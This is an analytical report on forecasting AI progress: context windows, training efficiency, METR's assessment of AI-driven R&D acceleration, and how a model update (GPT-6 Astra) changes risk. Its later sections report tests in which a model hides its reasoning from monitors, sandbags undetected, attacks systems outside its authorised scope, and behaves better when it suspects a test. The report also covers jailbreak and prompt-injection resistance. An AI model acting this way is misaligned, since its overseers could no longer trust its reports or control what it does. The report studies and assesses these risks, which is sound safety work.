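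Output limits have also risen. Kumari (2026), in *From coding to cyber defence*, reports that Google raised its limit from 64,000 tokens to a million with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 300,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. Google wanted the model to work longer without interruption, including reasoning for hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task. Eastern Eye describes one such job, in which Argon replaced 32,000 lines of specialised code in a video decoder. The new version ran 2.7 times as fast as an earlier rewrite in the same language and produced identical video.

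The output limit rose 16-fold in a single step, which used up most of the room for growth. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个* (杨, 2026) reports that Argon's input, reasoning and output share one window of 1,048,576 tokens. Google therefore can't raise the output limit further without a longer window. Forecasters also can't extrapolate a growth rate from one increase.

### Learning on the job from a long context

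Longer context windows could be useful for more than reading long documents. Epoch AI argues that if a window could hold months of work, a model could keep learning on the job without any change to its weights, much as a new employee improves over months by remembering what worked. Researchers call this ability continual learning.

How long the window would have to be depends on how the work is recorded. Epoch AI first assumes a screen recording with two images a second and 250 tokens per image:

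1,000,000 / (2 × 250) = 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour

On the same assumptions, 10 million tokens would hold about six hours of recording, and 10 billion would hold about eight months of recording around the clock, or nearly 700 eight-hour working days.

Text takes up far less space. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at a speaking speed of 125 words a minute, which adds 60,000 tokens. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. A million-token window would hold ten days of this text, and the 10-million-token windows already available would hold more than three months.

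In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that nothing prevented a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks a lifetime's experience would be well over a billion tokens once it includes reading, images and other sensations. At Epoch AI's rate for text, 100 million words would last less than four years, which would still be plenty for learning one job.

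The more serious doubt is whether a model would learn from what it had stored, since Hong and colleagues found that performance declines as inputs get longer. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine business, some models went off course and lost large sums well before their windows were full. Users also find that a model can fixate on earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so they start a new one. A complete record of a year's work would include mistakes that a model could fixate on in the same way.

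Lee suspects that attention itself causes the problem. Dense attention always covers the whole context, whereas a person writing an article doesn't think about every breakfast they have ever eaten. He expects performance to drop more on work that takes people weeks or months than on retrieval tests, because such work is both longer and more complex. The 2026 retrieval scores rose sharply in models that his 2025 evidence didn't cover, which weakens his case. He could still be right, because finding a passage is much easier than drawing a lesson from thousands of episodes.

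Some skill may also never appear in a written record. An experienced engineer may sense that a design will cause trouble without being able to explain why. Epoch AI responds that experience needs less summarising when the window is much larger, and that a model could use idle time to work through its recent experience and connect it with what it already knows. Developers might also store the experience as a trained KV cache, which could preserve more than text does. These are proposals, and an employer would still have to record the work and give the model access to it.

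Rereading also costs money. If a model accepted a year's 35 million tokens, rereading them at Fable 5.2's cached price of $0.20 per million would cost $7 per step, or $1,400 over a 200-step task. A short file of lessons would cost almost nothing to reread, and it can already help. Latent Space reports that IBM researchers extracted reusable tips from agents' past runs and raised task completion on AppWorld, a test with simulated apps, from 69.6% to 73.2%, and the share of scenario goals achieved from 50.0% to 64.3%.

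Very long windows are therefore one possible route to continual learning, and storing notes is another that requires less compute. Forecasters interested in continual learning should measure it directly, by giving an agent a series of related jobs and checking whether it does the later ones better than an agent that starts each job fresh.

### Longer training episodes

Longer context windows also let developers train agents on longer tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt, called an episode, can contain more reasoning and more actions when the window is longer.

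Epoch AI expects longer context windows to help models work coherently for weeks or months. Tasks that long give very little feedback. A research project may take months to show whether its direction was good, so a developer needs many long attempts to get even one success to learn from. Long contexts also help a second model check lengthy results and help developers generate practice tasks.

Long episodes slow down research. The AI researcher Noam Brown points out that experiments are much harder to iterate on when a model takes three hours to respond. If a developer adjusts the weights only after each round of episodes has finished, it can fit 720 rounds of one-hour episodes into 30 days, but only four rounds of week-long episodes. Running more episodes in parallel increases the number of attempts per round, but not the number of rounds.

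A training episode can be longer than one window. A developer can train a model with compaction switched on, so that it learns to write summaries it can work from later. Episode length can therefore also grow while the stated window stays the same.

### Which quantity to forecast

The stated context window is a poor guide to future capabilities, because agents already process far more text than fits in it. Window sizes also change in occasional steps that depend on companies' product decisions, so a growth rate doesn't describe them well. It is better to forecast the chance of a particular step, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google offering a window of more than 2 million tokens by the end of 2027.

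None of the three has gone beyond 2 million in the 30 months since May 2024. A rough rule for a situation that has lasted T months is to give it a T / (T + t) chance of lasting another t months:

30 / (30 + 12) ≈ 71%

That leaves a 29% chance of a longer window within a year. A forecaster might raise that estimate because caches have become so small and competitors offer 10 million tokens, or lower it because agents compact their context so early.

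Usable length is the trend most worth forecasting, because it determines which jobs a model can do in one reading and it has kept improving. The forecast should name a test that is hard for current models, set the required accuracy in advance, and treat the context window as the upper limit on usable length.

Suppose the best model reaches 80% on a new multi-document test at lengths up to 50,000 tokens. At 5-fold growth a year, its successor would manage 250,000 tokens a year later, which fits within a million-token window. At 28-fold growth, the trend would give 1.4 million tokens, but the window would limit the model to a million. The forecast of usable length depends on the 29% only in the second case.

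## Estimating training efficiency and using it in forecasts

Models can become far more capable over several years while their context windows stay the same size. Some of that progress comes from larger training runs, and some from improvements in training efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency range from about 2-fold to 60-fold. The data are poor, and the estimates measure different things.

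Developers of closed models rarely publish how much computation they used or what they changed, so researchers estimate training efficiency by fitting curves to past results, comparing models of equal capability, or training old and new designs themselves.

### Fitting performance to computation and date

Forecasters most often quote the 8-month halving time from a 2024 study by Epoch AI, which means efficiency improves by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 3, each year. The researchers used models from 2012 to 2023 to fit equations relating a model's size, training data and date to how well it predicted text.

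A simplified version shows how the method works:

score = constant + a × log₁₀(computation) + b × years

Suppose the fit shows that ten times the computation adds 10 points, and that a model trained a year later with the same computation scores 5 points more. Gaining those 5 points by increasing computation alone would take 10^(5/10), or about 3.2, times as much, so efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.2 in a year.

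Models used more computation over time, which makes the effects of computation and date hard to separate in the equation. A 2023 model was both newer and larger than a 2019 one, so either difference could have improved its score. Epoch AI attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to more computation and data, and 5% to 40% to better algorithms.

Equations of this kind may also falsely assume that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Epoch AI's Anson Ho describes a criticism of one of his own papers for this in a February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Correcting the assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

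### Comparing models of equal capability

A more direct method is to pick a capability level and see how much computation each new model needed to reach it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did this for models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. At each level, MIRI kept only the models that needed less computation than any before them and drew a line through them.

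The lines had very different slopes. A weighted average gave the 60-fold a year in the title, meaning the computation needed halves every two months. The median slope gave 16-fold a year. The analysis estimates about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 200-fold.

With so few models at each level, one unusual pair can produce an absurd estimate of the annual efficiency gain. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, over a year.

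Comparing models released further apart gives a steadier estimate. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Ho converts that difference into an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year, using the relationship between computation and MMLU scores in other GPT models.

### Retraining old and new methods

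In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained their own models to compare modern transformers, the attention-based design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, the leading design before 2017. They also swapped individual parts of a transformer for older versions. All the models were tiny by current standards, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

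Most changes saved less than half of the computation, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for improvements that the team didn't test raised the total to about 76-fold. Epoch AI's trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period.

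Much of the missing gain appears only in larger models. At a fairly easy target for predicting text, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation. At a harder target, it needed a twenty-ninth. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the scale of 2023 training runs, about 10²² arithmetic operations:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---:|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
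| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| All other changes | 2.6× |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** |

The second row refers to the 2022 "Chinchilla" result, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training text. The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total comes to about 2.1 times a year.

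If most of the gain depends on scale, a yearly rate can be misleading. Suppose developers switched to transformers in 2018, when the switch cut training compute by a factor of 10, and then only built bigger models. By 2025, the same switch cuts compute by a factor of 100. A fit to the data would show algorithms improving tenfold over those seven years, even though they had not changed.

The estimated efficiency gain also depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

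These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so reaching 2023 scale means extending the curve more than 100,000-fold. The study also leaves out reasoning models and other developments since 2023. It is strong evidence that efficiency gains vary with scale, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 3,360.

### How much comes from better data

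None of these experiments tested better training data, which may be the largest source of recent gains. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. Ho argues that the two designs aren't different enough to explain a gain that large.

Their training data differ much more. Developers once used largely unfiltered web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text, generate more of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year on data, which strongly suggests that it matters. Ho notes that models improved in the year before his review without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale.

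A public project gives a rough idea of the proportions. Nanochat, released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

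Only the total is measured, and its split among factors is largely guesswork. If the split is about right, data contributed more than any other factor, and better learning algorithms alone improved efficiency by only about 26% a year.

It isn't settled how much of the efficiency gain comes from data. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. Ho concludes that data and scale both matter, but that neither fully explains the measured rates of progress.

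### Why catching up is faster than leading

MIRI's 60-fold rate describes how quickly the training computation needed for an existing capability falls, not how quickly the best models improve. Distillation accounts for a large part of the difference between the two rates. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the model it was distilled from and needed 3% as much training computation.

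Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computation to train a new leading model, then distils it into a smaller one using 3 units. Anyone who counts only the second run will record a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But the small model depends on the large one, and the developer can't use the same method to train a better leading model because it has no better model to distil.

Developers trying to catch up know which methods worked and can aim at a published benchmark score. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months and with less training computation. This is less surprising if training methods become several times more efficient each year and DeepSeek learned partly from other models' output. A forecast of when smaller developers will match today's best models should therefore use a higher rate of efficiency improvement than a forecast of progress in the best models.

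| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023, fitted to past models | about 3× |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cost of matching an existing level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms at the growing scale of large training runs, 2012–2023 | about 2.1× |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's best guess for all training, data included | 10× (2× to 50×) |

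### From efficiency to effective compute

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. If computation grows 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold. After a year, a developer can train a model that would have taken 15 times the original computation with the original methods. The next table shows the same calculation for yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold and 10-fold. The last column gives the years until effective compute has grown 1,000-fold, calculated as ln(1,000) divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

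| Efficiency gain per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | Time to 1,000× |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5× | 7.5× | 422× | 3.4 years |
| 3× | 15× | 3,375× | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 50× | 125,000× | 1.8 years |

After three years, the highest forecast is almost 300 times the lowest. The dates when the forecasts reach a given level are much closer together, because all three grow exponentially. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore matters less when forecasting a date than when forecasting a quantity.

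The table treats computation and efficiency as independent, which they aren't if efficiency gains depend on scale. Ho quotes measurements in which the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3 times to 26 times as computation increased 30-fold, so the advantage grew roughly as computation to the power of 0.4. If this pattern holds, 5-fold annual growth in computation brings an efficiency gain of 5^0.4, or 1.9-fold, and effective compute grows 9.5-fold a year. If a shortage of chips or electricity slowed computation growth to 2-fold a year, the efficiency gain would fall to 1.3-fold and effective compute growth to 2.6-fold.

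### Ways to count a gain twice or in the wrong place

Forecasters can overestimate progress by confusing gains in training efficiency with falls in the cost of running a model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls threefold a year, which matches Epoch AI's threefold gain in training efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the match is a coincidence, and that the lower running costs come mostly from distilling better large models into small ones. A forecaster who multiplied fivefold growth in computation by both factors would get 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instead of 15.

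A forecast can count gains from data or hardware twice. Ho's 10-fold rate already includes better data, so multiplying it by a separate factor for data counts the same gain again. For hardware, suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who estimates its computation from the number of chips, assuming 60% use, has already counted that gain.

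Epoch AI warned in 2024 that its large-scale results don't carry over to small training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from hardware over ten years. A small laboratory that relied on the 22,000-fold figure would overestimate its algorithmic gains by a factor of about 1,000. The error also matters for laws that set thresholds in training computation, because the level of capability a fixed threshold covers can change at a different rate than the large-scale figure implies.

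### When AI speeds up the research

All these rates come from periods when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over part of it, efficiency could improve faster, which would make the next systems better at research and speed up the gains further.

The returns to research, r, determine whether such a loop speeds up or dies out. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which quadruples efficiency if r = 2 but raises it by only 41% if r = 0.5. In the usual models, progress with a fixed amount of hardware keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and dies out if r is below 1.

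Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho points out that many of them are based on efficiency growing 3-fold a year, so using his higher rate of 10-fold would raise them. But they also treat gains from larger training runs as the work of researchers, and correcting for that would lower them. On balance, he thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he did before, but still possible.

Another obstacle is that research is hard to divide. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of splitting up, coordinating and combining their work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, because each experiment depends on the one before, extra researchers can't finish it more than ten times as fast. Trammell says models of runaway progress leave out how good the available methods for dividing work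 are, and that AI might improve those methods too.

Partial automation has similar limits. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before METR's assessment of Anthropic, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, experiments also need computation, and some progress comes from larger training runs.

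### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

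METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

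Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, mostly by assisting human researchers, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had explained in May that people who report such gains may be counting extra tasks that AI does quickly but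 that weren't worth doing before.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

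Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR identified. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the work.

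For efficiency alone to double the pace of progress on the index, the yearly efficiency gain would have to much more than double. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, and effective compute used to grow 15-fold a year. Progress 1.9 times as fast would then require growth of 15^1.9, or about 170-fold, a year. If computation still grew 5-fold, efficiency would have to improve 34-fold a year instead of 3-fold. A jump that large is hard to believe, so part of the faster rise probably has other causes, such as models that reason for longer during the tests.

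### Checking a forecast against the capabilities index

The public ECI can be used as a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning. Scores rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024. The line for reasoning models ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

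GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is therefore a fair test. The line predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 166. If the public frontier had moved twice as fast since October 2025, it would have reached about 178.

Progress in Anthropic's released models has accelerated somewhat. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's scores rose about 13 points a year. From then to Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 in September 2026, they rose about 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times as fast. If the second period ends with Fable 5 in June instead, the ratio is 1.7. Both ratios are within METR's range but below its central estimate, which also draws on models that Anthropic hadn't released.

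The line gives 170 for 1 January 2027, with an interval of 166 to 176. A released model well above 176 by then would suggest that the faster pace inside Anthropic had reached the public frontier.

The index can also constrain a forecast based on effective compute. If computation has grown 5-fold a year, the number of index points gained per tenfold increase in effective compute depends on the assumed efficiency gain. With a 3-fold efficiency gain, for example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so 14 points a year means 14 / log₁₀(15), or 11.9 points per tenfold increase. The last column shows the forecast if growth in computation then slows to 2-fold a year.

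| Efficiency gain per year | Points per tenfold increase | Next year, computation 5× | Next year, computation 2× |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5× | 16.0 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 3× | 11.9 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 10× | 8.2 | 14 | 10.7 |

As long as past growth rates continue, the choice of efficiency estimate doesn't affect the forecast, because a higher estimate also implies a smaller gain from each tenfold increase. The choice matters once growth in computation slows. Even the lowest figure in the last column could then be too high, since it assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate with smaller increases in scale.

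## Judging whether an update changes a model's risk profile

A capabilities index measures how capable a model is, but risk also depends on who uses it, what it costs them and who monitors it. An assessor of a new version should ask four questions in order. Can the model finish harmful work that the old one lost track of? Who can now afford that work? Did anyone test the safeguards at the new context lengths and budgets? Can overseers still follow what the model is doing? OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence on all four for the step from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and the answers are mixed.

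### Harmful work the old model couldn't finish

Serious cyberattacks take many steps. Suppose an intrusion has 10 steps and a model gets through each one 90% of the time. It completes 35% of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). If a new version gets through each step 95% of the time, it completes 60%.

Astra improved by about that much on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, with an average success rate of 59% compared with 27% for Sol. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

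OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools and a goal, but no hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" rating also requires them during development.

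Astra and Sol have the same size context window, so a longer one can't explain these gains. Astra's searchable notes may have helped. When Anthropic tested its own models on the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's play three times as much as Opus 4.8's.

An assessor can also distinguish skill at individual stages of an attack from the ability to handle long tasks by testing each stage separately, with the correct results of the earlier stages supplied. If the model's success rates on these tests imply that it should complete 35% of whole attacks but it completes only 10%, the shortfall comes from difficulty with long tasks. A new version that closes this gap has become better at handling long tasks, while higher success rates on the individual stages show that the model has become more skilled.

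Without such a test, the cause stays unclear. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 of The Last Ones, the 32-step network test, and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

### Who can afford it

Suppose a criminal has $1,000 and a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts. At $100 an attempt, the money buys 10 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. At $10 an attempt, it buys 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

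Like the earlier formula for retries, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Sol's results on SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out what a program does without its source code, don't fit that assumption. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved about 96% (1 − 0.441⁴) within four, but it solved 68.7%. Most of the tasks it failed on the first attempt were still unsolved after the fourth.

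The average success rate is 5% in every row of the next table, but the effect of a tenfold price cut varies enormously.

| How success is spread over targets | $100 an attempt | $10 an attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every target: 5% chance per attempt | 40% | 99% |
| Half the targets: 10% chance; the rest: none | 33% | 50% |
| A tenth of the targets: 50% chance; the rest: none | 10% | 10% |

These are the chances of breaking into one chosen target. A criminal who will take any victim can spread the attempts over 100 targets, which brings the chance of at least one success back to about 99%, provided the targets don't all share the same defences. Cheaper attempts therefore help indiscriminate crime, such as ransomware, more than an attack on one chosen organisation.

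Astra made attacks only slightly cheaper at first. Irregular estimated its cost per success at about a third of Sol's, but assumed the same price per token for both models. Astra's launch prices were 2.5 times Sol's, so a success cost about 83% as much as with Sol. Astra changed the risk more by succeeding at things Sol couldn't do.

An attacker must also get past the safeguards. If that takes $20,000 of skilled work, cutting the price of an attempt from $100 to $10 lowers the total cost of 10 attempts by only 4%. If the attacker can reuse the same workaround for 1,000 attempts, the cut lowers the total cost by 75%, which makes cheaper tokens much more dangerous.

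### Safeguards at the new lengths and budgets

A refusal test with single questions doesn't measure how a model handles an attacker who keeps trying for days, or how it behaves as an agent reading thousands of pages written by strangers. Some of those pages may contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to redirect the agent. In OpenAI's automated tests, Sol resisted 96.23% of such injections and Astra resisted 99.79%.

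If attacks are independent, an agent that faces 100 of them in a long session has a 2% chance of withstanding them all at Sol's failure rate and an 81% chance at Astra's. Astra fails about one-eighteenth as often per attack, but it would lose that whole advantage if it worked long enough to face 18 times as many attacks.

Repeated attempts also matter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Without the other safeguards used in production, Astra refused 98.2% of jailbreaks that sought help with severe biological harm, while Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison understates how well Sol would do on new attacks, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which makes Astra's score more convincing.

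OpenAI also let attackers adapt over several turns. When an attacker had n attempts, the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. Astra again did better than earlier models. Assessors should use this measure and plot it against the number of attempts, just as capability testers plot success against tokens.

Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on mostly simple tasks, using an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could restart or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, and found none. Five people working full-time would reach 1,000 hours in about five weeks, so a determined group could exceed this effort. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

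An attacker can also split a long operation into harmless-looking requests. To catch this, Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour can't link some API requests to each other because they have no persistent conversation identifier. An assessor should check whether the safeguards have access to as much of the history as the model does.

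### Following the model's reasoning

Overseers often rely on a second model, a monitor, to read the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less and left out more of the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but in two it remained. In one of those two, planted information changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave an unrelated justification in its reasoning.

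Astra can also do more without written reasoning. In AISI's tests under that condition, its 50% time horizon on maths problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A gain in token efficiency can therefore leave overseers with less evidence than they had before.

OpenAI tested the consequences by ordering Astra to attack an off-limits system. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor existed, the model wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught far fewer attacks. Some successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught every one.

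A model's actions are less informative when it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor reading their reasoning detected nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This makes capability tests less reliable, since a low score might be deliberate.

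These results show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. But when OpenAI asked the models to solve hard maths problems in secret while writing software, neither managed it undetected, so work that needs long reasoning is still detectable.

OpenAI hasn't established why Astra controls its reasoning so much better. It found that this control increased along with the ability to work without writing out reasoning, and it is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or punish the content of the reasoning.

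AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less readable in later turns, and up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from its long simulated attacks. An assessor should therefore test the monitor late in a long session, at the effort setting that customers use. A second comparison at equal reasoning length helps find the cause of any decline.

### One update, several directions

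The table compares some of the results for the two models. The 48% figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the others come from the system card.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| FrontierCyber challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Higher |
| Maths without written reasoning | 3.6 min | 30.9 min | Higher |
| Obeyed instructions on how to write its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% | Higher |
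| Refused jailbreaks on severe biological harm | 10.3% | 98.2% | Lower |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% | Lower |
| Went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% | Lower |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 | Lower |

An average of these rows would mean little, because they concern different threats. Better refusals protect against a customer who asks for help with an attack, but much less against someone who steals the weights and retrains the model, who would keep all of its new skill.

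The test that showed the fall from 48% to 0% followed an incident in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in the surrounding test systems, which the model had no permission to attack. Sol's figure varies with the test's settings and version, and OpenAI's system card reports 55.4% at maximum effort and 59.6% in a later version of the test. Astra did not attack those systems in either case.

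Astra still leaves its authorised scope in other settings. AISI simulated difficult cyber tests in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by writing malicious code for an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs. An assessor who saw only OpenAI's test might have concluded that the problem was solved.

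Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding tasks where either model showed suspicion. This supports a real improvement, though a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

Little of this can be credited to context length, which didn't change, or to efficiency. OpenAI attributes the better behaviour to its choice of training data and its grading during training. It attributes the resistance to jailbreaks to training against attacks. Efficiency plausibly contributed to two of the increases in risk. Astra gets further in an attack with a given number of tokens, and it leaves less reasoning to inspect.

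### When the same ability arrives without safeguards

A closed model's safeguards protect the public only until someone releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. Anyone can then run the open-weight model privately and remove its refusals. AISI needed only a few repeat attempts to get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber capability. The leading open model was GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in early and mid-2025. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since July. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026.

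If open-weight models stayed 6 to 7 months behind, one would match Astra's cyber skill between early March and early April 2027. This estimate assumes that open-weight developers can reproduce the latest jump as quickly as earlier ones, but AISI's figures can't show whether they can. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

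The open model's lower price widens access further. At the developers' advertised prices, tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5, about 45 times the $0.28 they cost with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI didn't run the open model through DeepSeek's own service, so the real costs may differ. An assessor should therefore judge a closed model twice, once with its safeguards and once as if the same capabilities were available cheaply without them.

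So far, more capable models haven't caused a visible surge in harm. Epoch AI's polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such surveys could miss attacks on companies, and the September poll came too early to capture much use of Astra.

### What defenders gain

Cheaper tokens also make more oversight affordable. The 200-step Fable 5.1 session priced earlier contains about 700,000 tokens of distinct material and costs $31.25. A monitor running on Gemini 4 Neon could read the complete record once for about $2.10, or 7% of the session's cost. The record would fit in one context window, so the monitor could connect a password copied at step 12 with a login at step 180.

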